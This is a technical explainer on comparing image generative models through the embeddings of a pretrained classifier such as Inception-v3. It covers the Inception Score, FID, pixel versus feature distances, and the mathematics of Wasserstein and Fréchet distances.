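# Comparing generative models in the feature space of a pretrained classifier

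## What does it mean to compare generative models in a feature space?

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new ones of the same kind. The examples can be sentences, sounds or protein structures, but in this report they are mostly images. To compare image generators in a feature space, researchers pass each generator's images through a neural network already trained for another task, usually naming the objects in photographs. The network turns each image into a list of numbers. Researchers do the same with a set of real images and measure how far apart the two collections of lists are. The generator whose lists are closer to those of the real images gets the better score.

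The best-known score of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017. Lower is better.

### Why the whole set matters

Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, treat real images as samples from an unknown probability distribution, p_r. The model has its own distribution, p_g, over the images it can produce, and training aims to bring p_g close to p_r. A distribution over images gives every possible image a probability, so it determines how often dogs appear, what fraction of them face left, and how rarely an image is pure static.

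No single image carries that information. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models, drawn as points in a plane next to the real data. Model A's points lie close to real points and cover them well. Model B also covers every real point, but many of its own points lie far from any real one. Model C's points all lie close to real data, but many real points have no generated point nearby. Someone who inspected Model C's images one at a time would find nothing wrong with them. The two qualities are usually called fidelity (whether the samples look real) and diversity (whether they cover the variety of the real data).

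Model C's fault is common in practice. Many image generators of the 2010s were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other: a generator turns random noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) describes how the generator can collapse until it produces the same output for any noise. If that output is a good picture, judging the images one at a time won't reveal the fault.

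### Why not use the likelihood?

Some models can be compared more directly by the probability they assign to held-out real images, with a higher probability being better. This quantity is the likelihood, and computing it requires a p_g that can be evaluated. A GAN maps noise to an image without computing how probable that image is. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) lists other difficult cases, including energy-based models, which give probabilities only up to a constant that is generally hard to compute.

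Even when a model's likelihood is available, it can be a poor guide to the quality of the model's images. Theis and colleagues repeat an argument that uses a mixture of two models, drawing from a good model p 1% of the time and from a white-noise model q 99% of the time. Nearly all of the mixture's samples are noise. Yet the probability it assigns to any image is at least 0.01 times the probability under p, so its log-likelihood is lower than p's by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). This is a small loss, since the log-likelihoods of different models of 32-by-32-pixel images can differ by thousands of nats. Conversely, a lookup table of training images gives convincing samples but a poor likelihood on new data.

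One workaround was to draw samples from the model, place a small Gaussian bump on each, and treat the sum of the bumps as an approximate p_g. Theis and colleagues advised against it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats, while samples from a simple k-means model scored 313.

People can judge images too, but the results depend on who judges and how the test is run. Salimans and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to distinguish real images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, from generated ones. The workers were right 78.7% of the time, and the researchers more than 95%. Workers who received feedback on their mistakes became better at spotting flaws, which made the same model look worse. This is one reason to want an automatic score that needs only samples from the model.

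### What a classifier computes

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Many classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its usual benchmark version has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, some as specific as "milk can" and "Japanese spaniel". *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced Inception-v3, the ImageNet classifier used to compute most of the scores discussed here. It has 42 layers and fewer than 25 million adjustable weights. The label it ranked most probable was wrong for 21.2% of the benchmark's validation images.

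Most of the classifier's layers slide small filters across the grid of numbers from the previous layer. Each filter produces a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers detect patterns like edges and patches of colour, and deeper layers combine these into textures and parts of objects. As the network gets deeper, the grids shrink and the number of maps grows. The input is 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, about 268,000 numbers. Midway through there are 768 maps of 17 by 17, and the last of these layers produces 2,048 maps of 8 by 8.

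The network then averages each map over its 64 positions. This leaves 2,048 numbers, one per map. An average shows how strongly a pattern occurs in the picture as a whole, and the position of the pattern is lost. Write f for the list of 2,048 averages. Each class c has its own weights w_c and offset b_c, and the last step computes a class score and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$z_c = w_c \cdot f + b_c, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

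Training adjusts all the weights so that the correct class gets a high probability. The class scores depend on the image only through f, so f has to contain whatever the network uses to tell the 1,000 classes apart.

To use the classifier for measurement, researchers freeze its weights and stop the computation at f. The shortened network is called a feature extractor. The vector f is the image's embedding, or feature vector, and the 2,048-dimensional space of embeddings is the feature space. The working assumption is that images with similar content lie close together in this space. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) stress that only one affine step, the z_c formula above, separates f from the class scores.

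### The three-step recipe

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, set out the procedure that most of these scores follow:

1. Embed the real and the generated images with the same feature extractor.
2. Describe how each set of embeddings is distributed in the feature space.
3. Measure the discrepancy between the two descriptions.

The real images are the reference set. Each step requires a choice, and the well-known scores differ mainly in steps 2 and 3.

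| Score | Description of each set | Measurement | Reference set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score | Predicted class probabilities | Difference between each image's probabilities and the average over all images | None |
| FID | Mean and covariance of the embeddings | Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians | Usually the training images |
| KID | The embeddings themselves | Average similarity of pairs within and across the sets | Real images |
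| Precision and recall | A region of small balls around the embeddings | Share of each set that falls inside the other's region | Real images, often a subset |

Networks other than Inception-v3 can serve as the feature extractor. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) mentions the same Gaussian comparison on embeddings from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and from DINOv2, which learned from images without human labels. The method scores video generators when the features come from a network for video clips, and protein generators when they come from one for protein structures. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, compute the distance with six networks. They note that the raw values can differ by orders of magnitude between networks, so comparing a value of 5 from one extractor with a value of 50 from another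 doesn't show which generator is better.

The description at step 2 discards information, and FID's description discards a great deal. Fifty thousand embeddings contain about 102 million numbers, while their mean and covariance contain about 2.1 million. Two quite different sets of embeddings can have the same mean and covariance. *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that FID compares Gaussian approximations of the two sets after a learned embedding, rather than the image distributions themselves. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) uses similarities between individual embeddings instead of Gaussian approximations.

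Every score that uses a reference set measures closeness to those particular images, so a generator of excellent watercolours would score badly against a set of photographs. The choice of reference set varies even within one benchmark. On ImageNet, FID normally uses statistics from the full training set, whereas the standard protocol for precision and recall, according to Vashist and colleagues, uses a subset of 10,000 real images.

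### From the Inception Score to FID

The first of these scores to catch on did not use the embeddings at all. Salimans and colleagues proposed the Inception Score in 2016 as a replacement for human raters, and it works from the classifier's final output:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here x is a generated image, p(y | x) is the list of class probabilities the classifier returns for it, and p(y) is the average of those lists over all generated images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The score is high when each image gets a confident label and the labels vary across the set. Because the score partly measures variety, Salimans and colleagues advised computing it on a large sample, such as 50,000 images.

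With 1,000 classes, the score lies between 1 and 1,000. A generator that always produces the same image gets 1, because each image's class probabilities equal the average over all images. To reach 1,000, a generator must spread its images evenly over the classes, and the classifier must assign each image to a single class with probability 1.

There was some evidence that the Inception Score tracked human opinion. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the 1% of their CIFAR-10 samples with the best scores, Mechanical Turk workers' accuracy at telling real images from generated ones fell from 78.7% to 71.4%. They also warned that optimising the score directly would yield adversarial examples, which are images that exploit quirks of the classifier.

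The formula uses no real images, so a generator can score higher than real data. Barratt and Sharma computed the score for ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and got roughly 64 with one common version of Inception-v3. A generator that output only one unmistakable, memorised picture for each class would score far higher. They also give a one-dimensional example in which the real data come from two overlapping bell curves, one per class, centred at −1 and +1. The generator with the highest possible score puts half its output at minus infinity and half at plus infinity, where the class is never in doubt, and so scores higher than the true distribution.

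Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* because the Inception Score does not use real data. They kept Inception-v3 but used the 2,048 averages from its final pooling layer instead of its class probabilities. They passed all the training images and 50,000 generated ones through the network, fitted a Gaussian to each set's features using their mean and covariance, and measured the distance between the two Gaussians.

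To test the new score, they damaged CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, in six ways: Gaussian noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl effect, randomly blackened or whitened pixels, and replacing up to 75% of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or, at worst, moved the wrong way. This is good evidence that FID was the better of the two scores. It is weaker evidence that FID can separate generators whose images all look good, which is how it is used now, because the differences between such generators are far harder to detect than a swirled face or a black rectangle.

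Nine years after its introduction, FID is still usually the main metric reported. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) calls it the "de facto arbiter of image generation", and *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) lists serious flaws in it but still describes it as the most widely reported metric. The protocol has also changed little. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) evaluates its models by comparing 50,000 generated images with the ImageNet training set, much as Heusel and colleagues did with their own datasets.

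Some papers now put the score in the title, as Xu and Wang do in *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach* (2026), whose full title includes its FID of 1.11. They also report the Inception Score (282), precision and recall. They chose the training checkpoint with the lowest FID and took all of these figures from it.

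## Why not compare images pixel by pixel?

The standard recipe first passes every image through a neural network, but FID, KID, precision and recall could all be computed on raw pixel values instead. A digital image is already a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. The squared Euclidean distance between two images of the same size is the sum of the squared differences between their matching numbers.

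Researchers mostly avoid comparing images pixel by pixel for two reasons. Pixel distance often doesn't match how similar images look to people, and images have so many pixels that the distance between two distributions of images is very hard to estimate from samples.

### Pixel distance and appearance

Two images can look the same and still be far apart when compared pixel by pixel. Consider an image of alternating black and white columns, each one pixel wide, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Shifting the pattern sideways by one column leaves it looking the same but flips the value of every pixel. Each of the N pixels adds 1 to the squared distance, for a total of N, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. A uniform grey image, with every pixel at 0.5, has a squared distance of only N/4 from the original. Random black-and-white static has about N/2, because about half of its pixels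 match by chance.

The effect is weaker in photographs, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, but it persists. Theis and colleagues cut a 28-by-28-pixel window from the top-left corner of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then moved the window down and right one pixel at a time, up to four pixels, and looked up each shifted crop's nearest neighbour among the original crops. In the examples they show, a two-pixel shift was enough to make a different picture the nearest neighbour, although the crop looked almost the same. Researchers often check for memorisation by printing generated images next to their nearest training images. A model that stored slightly shifted copies of its training set would pass this check.

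The same problem affects comparisons between whole sets of images. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, computed the same scores twice, once on pixels and once on the features of a ResNet (another image classifier) trained on ImageNet. They drew two separate sets of 2,000 real images and shifted a growing share of one set by up to 4 pixels or rotated it by up to 15 degrees. The scores stayed almost constant in feature space, but all the distance-based scores rose in pixel space, as if the altered photographs came from a different source.

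Pixel distance also has a bias towards blur. The grey image in the stripes example is the average of the striped image and its shifted copy, and it is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The same holds for any collection of images. If X and X′ are two images drawn independently from the collection and μ is its average image, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X - X'\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\|X - \mu\|^2$$

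On average, the squared pixel distance between two real photographs is twice the squared distance between a real photograph and the blurry average of all the photographs.

Xu and colleagues saw this happen with the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. They grouped the training images into 50 clusters and, in one of two sets of real images, replaced the images in more and more clusters with the cluster's average image. This simulates a generator that has lost variety, so the distance between the two sets should rise. It rose in feature space but fell in pixel space, where the averages counted as closer to the real set than a fresh sample of real images did.

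Pixel distance also works poorly as a training objective. Wasserstein GANs contain a network, the critic, that is meant to estimate the pixel-space Wasserstein distance between real and generated images. In *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) trained these models on celebrity faces with two versions of the critic. The generator produced blurry faces when the critic closely approximated the true distance between batches of images, and realistic faces when the critic approximated it badly. Stanczuk and colleagues also found that a perfect generator, which returns actual images from the dataset, gets a larger (worse) batch distance from real images on average than a set of cluster centres. The k-means model that outscored real MNIST digits in Theis and colleagues' test probably benefited from the same effect.

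### The number of dimensions

A 256-by-256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, so each image is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Even if pixel distance matched human perception perfectly, estimating the distance between two distributions in that space would take an impractically large number of samples.

If a distribution fills a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the cube can be cut into 1/ε^d cells with sides of length ε. A set of n samples can occupy at most n cells, so the samples can reach every cell only if ε is at least n^(−1/d). A typical point of the distribution therefore lies roughly n^(−1/d) from the nearest sample, and no transport plan can move it a shorter distance to reach a sample. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, credit R. M. Dudley with showing in the 1960s that, for a distribution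 spread continuously over a bounded region in more than two dimensions, the expected Wasserstein distance between the distribution and n samples from it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d).

The table gives this quantity for 50,000 samples, the usual number in an FID calculation. It also gives 2^d, the factor by which the number of samples must grow to halve the quantity.

| Dimensions d | n^(−1/d) for n = 50,000 | Growth in n needed to halve it |
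|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.027 | 8 times |
| 20 | 0.58 | about 1 million times |
| 2,048 | 0.995 | about 10^616 times |
| 196,608 | 0.99994 | about 10^59,185 times |

A transport distance between two finite sets of images is therefore mostly an artefact of the sample size, and even two sets from the same source come out far apart. This excess distance can also change the ranking of generators, because it is smaller for a set of blurred averages than for a set of real photographs.

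Nearest neighbours can also be unreliable in pixel space. Suppose that each coordinate of each point is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In 196,608 dimensions, the squared distance between two points averages 32,768, with a standard deviation of about 87. The distances from one point to the nearest and farthest of 50,000 others then differ by only a few per cent, and a small disturbance can change which one is nearest. Precision and recall use a ball around each image that extends to one of its nearest neighbours, so they would depend on these small differences.

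The argument needs correcting for real images, because their pixels depend heavily on one another. Photographs therefore occupy a thin, curved region of pixel space, where far fewer than 196,608 numbers are enough to specify a position. Statisticians call the number needed the intrinsic dimension. Weed and Bach prove that the convergence rate depends on the distribution's intrinsic dimension, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. They also show that some distributions converge much faster at small sample sizes than in the long run. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) reports a similar pattern for classifiers. The number of training samples they needed closely tracked the intrinsic dimension, and the number of pixels had little effect.

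Stanczuk and colleagues cite an estimate of around 20 for the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 and CelebA, so the second row of the table is the realistic one. They computed the Wasserstein distance between pairs of samples drawn from the same 20-dimensional Gaussian, so the true distance was zero. With 10,000 points in each sample, the estimate was still far from zero. By extending the trend line, they estimated that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10^20 points, and an error of 0.01 more than 10^40. Those figures are extrapolated across many orders of magnitude, but their rough size agrees with the theory.

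Moving to a feature space does not remove this difficulty. An Inception-v3 embedding still has 2,048 numbers, compared with 196,608 for the image. Embeddings also have an intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than their length. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018) proposes a method for mapping feature vectors down to their intrinsic dimension, and gives the example of a face representation where it is 10. But the images themselves already had a low intrinsic dimension, so switching to features may help much less than the drop from 196,608 to 2,048 suggests. Xu and colleagues found that even with ResNet features, the Wasserstein distance could not tell real images from generated ones with fewer than 1,000 samples, whereas FID and a kernel distance needed far fewer. FID gets around the problem mainly because it needs only a mean and a covariance from each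 set.

The dimension argument therefore applies to raw transport distances in any high-dimensional space, so it is a rather weak reason to prefer features to pixels. The case for features depends more on whether distances between features agree with human perception.

### Do deep features agree with people?

The main evidence comes from Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph and two altered versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. They collected about 484,000 answers, each of which took about three seconds.

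There were three kinds of alteration. Some were simple edits such as noise, blur, colour changes, small shifts and JPEG compression, alone or in pairs. Others were the outputs of 96 small neural networks, trained only briefly so that their outputs would contain typical network artefacts. The rest came from real algorithms for enlarging images, interpolating video frames, removing blur from video and colouring black-and-white photographs.

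Zhang and colleagues then tested how often different distance measures picked the same version as people. Five people judged each test case, and a measure's score was the share who agreed with it, so matching four of the five earned 80%. People don't always agree with each other either. If a share p prefers one version, two randomly chosen people agree with probability p² + (1−p)², which came to 73.9% over all the test sets.

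To get a distance from a network, they fed it both patches and took the feature maps from several layers. They scaled the feature vector at each position to unit length, took the squared difference between the two patches, averaged over positions, and summed over layers. They tried three ImageNet classifiers (SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG), networks trained without labels, and a network with random weights. They also tried adding a weight for each feature map in the classifiers, fitted to part of the human answers. This version is known as LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity).

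| Measure | All test sets | Simple edits | Real algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73.9% | 80.8% | 69.5% |
| Pixel distance | 63.2% | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| SSIM, a hand-designed similarity formula | 63.1% | 60.3% | 59.8% |
| Untrained network | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.1% |
| Best network trained without labels | 68.4% | 69.8% | 64.4% |
| VGG | 67.0% | 70.1% | 62.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 68.6% | 73.3% | 64.0% |
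| AlexNet | 68.9% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| AlexNet with fitted weights | 69.8% | 73.9% | 65.3% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Trained networks close about half of the gap between pixel distance's score and people's, while an untrained network closes about a tenth. Training therefore matters, but it doesn't require labels, since networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or to predict some colour channels from others did about as well as the classifiers.

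Feature distance has its largest advantage over pixel distance on simple edits, including the shifts that pixel distance handles badly. On the outputs of real algorithms, AlexNet's lead over pixel distance was less than 5 points and VGG's was just over 2. For coloured photographs, pixel distance beat VGG, 63.5% to 60.2%.

Which patch is "closer" may be a matter of opinion, so a second experiment used a question with a right answer. People saw an original patch and an altered one for a second each and said whether they were the same. Measures that did well on the first test also did well on this one (correlation 0.93). Zhang and colleagues also retrained whole networks on the human answers. This improved results on the kinds of alteration the networks had trained on, but on the output of real algorithms the retrained networks did worse than those with only fitted weights.

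These results concern pairs of small patches that show the same thing. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches to keep the subject of the picture from influencing the answers. The results don't show whether the finding extends to FID, which uses averaged features from one late layer of a different network. Naeem and colleagues cite the study as the reasoning behind measuring distances in feature space, but it came after FID, so it can't have been the reason for the original choice.

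Later work suggests that a network can improve on pixels without being trained. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison using a ResNet with random weights, and most of the scores still behaved sensibly, though the Wasserstein distance became very noisy. Untrained networks did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' study, however, probably because predicting which of two damaged patches a person will call closer is harder than telling a set of real photographs from a set of 2018-era GAN samples.

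Severo, Theis and Ballé (2023) introduce LASI in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric*, whose title is a reply to Zhang and colleagues. LASI needs no neural network or training. It computes an embedding for each image by solving a weighted least-squares problem, a kind of linear regression. It is an alternative to LPIPS for comparing one image with another, not a score for generators.

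Researchers moved to features even for comparing single images. To measure how faithfully a model could reconstruct a given photograph, Rubenstein, Li and Roblek (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Generative Models with Encoders*, used the distance between Inception features because pixel distance might not match perception. When they trained a generator directly to minimise the reconstruction error on real photographs, the images were blurry.

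### Staying with pixels: patches at several scales

In *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017) tried to avoid both problems while still using pixels, by comparing small patches instead of whole images. They reasoned that a good generator should match the local structure of the training images at every scale.

"Progressive Growing of GANs" splits each image into a Laplacian pyramid, a stack of versions that starts at 16 by 16 pixels and doubles in size up to full resolution, with each new level holding only the detail missing from the previous one. At each level, it takes 128 random patches of 7 by 7 pixels from each of 16,384 images, about 2.1 million patches in total, and normalises the mean and spread of each colour channel. It then compares the real and generated patches using the sliced Wasserstein distance, which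 averages one-dimensional transport distances along random directions, in this case 512 of them.

Comparing patches solves much of this problem. A patch has 147 numbers instead of 196,608, there are millions of patches, and each one-dimensional distance is easy to estimate. Position also matters far less. The striped image and its shifted copy contain the same kinds of patch, so they would be rated nearly identical, while the grey image would be rated different because it has no stripes.

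Karras and colleagues tested the measure on a series of GANs that they improved step by step. On CelebA faces at 128 by 128 pixels, the average distance over the four scales fell from 9.28 for the baseline to 2.96 for the final model (in thousandths). The final images looked clearly better, but MS-SSIM, an older measure that compares generated images with each other to detect a lack of variety, barely changed (0.2854 against 0.2828). Reducing the number of images per training step from 64 to 16 produced unnatural pictures and raised the patch distance to 46.23. The separate scales also made it possible to see that growing the network during training cut the distance more at the finest scale (from 12.99 to 4.62) than at the coarsest (from 8.73 to 6.06). However, the researchers checked these results only against their own view of the images, without a formal study of human judgements.

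Patches carry little information about what a picture shows. The finest ones describe noise and the sharpness of edges. Even at the coarsest scale, a patch covers less than half of the image's width, and the measure ignores the patch's position, so a face with its features in the wrong places could score quite well. Karras and colleagues said that their own images still fell short of making sense as scenes. For example, some objects that should be straight came out curved, an error that a 7-by-7 patch is poorly suited to detecting.

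FID appeared in the same year, gave a single number instead of one per scale, and used features that respond to objects as well as textures. Researchers probably came to prefer it for these reasons, though they adopted it gradually rather than because of a decisive experiment. Slicing has lasted better than the use of patches. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the sliced Wasserstein distance to Inception-v3 embeddings and reports that 5,000 images are enough for it to replace an FID computed on 50,000.

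## How is the Wasserstein distance between two sets of embeddings computed?

After embedding, each set of images is a cloud of points in 2,048 dimensions. The Wasserstein distance between two clouds measures how far the points must move, at minimum, to turn one cloud into the other. FID replaces each cloud with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance, which reduces a slow calculation to a short formula. A difference between the clouds therefore affects the score only if it changes a mean or a covariance.

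### The transport problem

Take n real embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and n generated ones y₁, …, yₙ. Pair every generated embedding with exactly one real embedding, and let the cost of the pairing be the average squared Euclidean distance between partners. The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest pairing:

$$W_2^2 = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x_i - y_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

Here π is a reordering of the numbers 1 to n that pairs x_i with y_π(i). Suppose the embeddings were single numbers, with real values 0, 2 and 5 and generated values 1, 3 and 9. Pairing 0 with 1, 2 with 3 and 5 with 9 gives a mean squared distance of (1 + 1 + 16)/3 = 6. Pairing 0 with 3, 2 with 1 and 5 with 9 gives about 8.7. The lowest mean over all six possible pairings is 6.

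For whole distributions, a pairing becomes a joint distribution of a real embedding X and a generated embedding Y, and the quantity to minimize is the expected value of ‖X − Y‖². *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem. Gaspard Monge's older version sends every point to a single destination, while Leonid Kantorovich's allows the mass at one point to be split between several. For two sets of the same size, both versions give the same answer.

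Computing time and slow convergence keep researchers from solving this problem directly on embeddings. The standard exact algorithm, the Hungarian method, takes on the order of n³ steps, according to *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher et al., 2024). With 50,000 images per set, n³ is about 10¹⁴, and the table of distances alone has 2.5 billion entries. Approximate methods need roughly n² log n steps, but a faster algorithm does not fix the slow convergence, which also affects pixels.

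Neither obstacle arises with one-dimensional data. Sorting two lists of n numbers and pairing the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on gives the pairing with the smallest total distance. Sorting takes about n log n steps.

### The Gaussian shortcut

The formula behind FID comes from asking how cheap a pairing could be if only the means and covariances were known. Write μ_r and Σ_r for the mean and covariance of the real embeddings and μ_g and Σ_g for those of the generated ones. Expanding the square gives, for any pairing,

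$$\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|^2 = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,K$$

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so Tr Σ_r is the total variance of the real embeddings. K, the covariance between X and Y, is the only term that depends on the pairing. The optimal pairing therefore makes X and Y vary together as closely as possible.

In one dimension, K equals the correlation between X and Y times their standard deviations σ_r and σ_g. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the lowest possible cost is

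$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g = (\mu_r-\mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

In more dimensions, the limit on the correlation becomes a condition on the joint covariance matrix of X and Y, which can't have negative eigenvalues. Under that condition, the largest possible value of Tr K is the trace of (Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½, where M^½ means the matrix that gives M when multiplied by itself. The product Σ_rΣ_g has the same eigenvalues as the matrix inside the brackets, which allows a shorter form:

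$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

If both distributions are Gaussian, the pairing that sends each real point x to T(x) = μ_g + A(x − μ_r) reaches this minimum, so the formula gives the exact squared Wasserstein distance. Here A is a symmetric matrix that stretches or squeezes the real distribution so that its covariance becomes Σ_g.

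For example, let the real embeddings have mean (0, 0) and variances 1 and 4 in two uncorrelated coordinates, and the generated embeddings have mean (1, 0) and variances 1 and 1. The difference in means contributes 1. The variances in the first coordinate are equal, so they contribute 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The standard deviations in the second coordinate are 2 and 1, so the variances there contribute 4 + 1 − 2·2 = 1. The total is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The map T moves every point one unit to the right and halves its second coordinate.

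The derivation assumes Gaussian data only at the step where the map reaches the minimum, so for any other pair of distributions the formula gives a lower bound on the true squared distance. FD can therefore understate how far apart two clouds are, but not overstate it. Wu credits the general result to a 1990 paper by Matthias Gelbrich and adds that the bound is also exact for some non-Gaussian pairs, such as two uniform distributions on ellipsoids.

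FD needs one pass through the embeddings to get the means and covariances, then the square root of the matrix product Σ_rΣ_g. This product isn't symmetric, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* points out that the routine most implementations use for the root can return imaginary numbers when a covariance matrix is singular, meaning that the data have no spread in some direction. The reference code for a protein version of the score fails for this reason on a set of 32 structures and works on a set of 40.

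### Where the name comes from

The term "Fréchet distance" has two meanings. FID uses the one that measures the distance between probability distributions. The other is a distance between curves, which goes back to Maurice Fréchet's 1906 thesis and is often explained as the shortest leash that lets a person and a dog walk along two paths without turning back.

FID takes its name from Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability laws. According to Wu, Fréchet considered every way that two random numbers with fixed individual distributions could depend on each other, and looked for the smallest root mean square difference between them. This is the transport problem in one dimension, and the calculation with the correlation coefficient above is essentially Fréchet's. In 1982 Dowson and Landau extended it to Gaussians in many dimensions and called the result the Fréchet distance.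 The same quantity is also called the Wasserstein distance, after a spelling of the name Vasershtein. Researchers usually quote FID without taking the square root, so its values are squared distances. Doubling the distance between the real and generated mean embeddings therefore quadruples the contribution from the means.

### Splitting the distance by direction

FD adds up differences over 2,048 dimensions and returns one number, so two generators can have the same score for unrelated reasons. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, by Yunghee Lee and Jaeyeon Kim, offers a way to take the number apart. The map T moves each real point x by some displacement x − T(x). For a direction w of length 1, the directional Fréchet distance is the average squared length of the displacement along w:

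$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x-T(x)))^2\big] = \big(w\cdot(\mu_r-\mu_g)\big)^2 + w^\top(I-A)\,\Sigma_r\,(I-A)\,w$$

I is the identity matrix. The term with the means comes from the gap between the two centres along w, and the other term comes from reshaping the spread. By Pythagoras's theorem, the values for any complete set of perpendicular directions add up to FD. In the worked example, the horizontal direction contributes 1, all from the means, and the vertical direction contributes 1, all from the spread.

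A direction's share of FD can be larger than the distance between the two clouds projected onto that direction. Suppose the real embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, and the generated ones have the same variances but a correlation of 0.6. Each coordinate has the same distribution in both sets, so the distance between the projections onto either coordinate is zero. FD is still about 0.21, half from each coordinate, because the map has to move points along both coordinates to produce the correlation.

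Lee and Kim applied this to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, using 30,000 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset as the reference set, and got an FID of 14.6. They then looked for the perpendicular directions that accounted for the largest shares of the score. The top one accounted for 24.0%, or about 3.5 points, and the next two for 3.8% and 2.5%. The remaining 70% was spread over more than 2,000 directions. About 85% of the top direction's share came from the difference between the means.

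To interpret the direction, they used CLIP to sort the COCO photographs by 24 photographic concepts, such as brightness or crowd density, and checked which concepts matched it. The closest was simplicity of composition, which runs from cluttered scenes to a single clean subject. The generated pictures were, on average, too simple. The shares are exact, but the label is approximate, since the combination of concepts that best reproduced the direction had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with it (1 would be a perfect match).

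### What two moments miss

Heusel and colleagues motivated FID with the fact that two distributions are identical if and only if every function in a sufficiently rich family has the same average under both. FID compares the averages of only a small part of such a family, the 2,048 features and their pairwise products. These averages are called the first two moments, and distributions can agree on both and still differ.

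A standard normal distribution and a fair coin with values −1 and +1 both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0. The true distance is not. The cheapest transport moves every positive number to +1 and every negative number to −1, at a cost of

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(|Z|-1)^2\big] = 2 - 2\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.40$$

where Z is a standard normal number. Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features*, draw five curves of this kind: a Gaussian, a uniform distribution, a Laplace distribution and two mixtures with two components each. The Fréchet distance between every pair is zero.

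These examples matter because Inception embeddings are not close to Gaussian, so they can differ in ways that their mean and covariance don't capture. Each feature is an average of numbers that the network has cut off at zero, so it can't be negative, and many values pile up near zero. Luzi and colleagues computed the features of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and tested each feature separately for normality. Every feature failed at the 1% level. With that many images, such a test detects even trivial departures from normality, but their histograms show a large one. Generated embeddings don't have to be Gaussian either.

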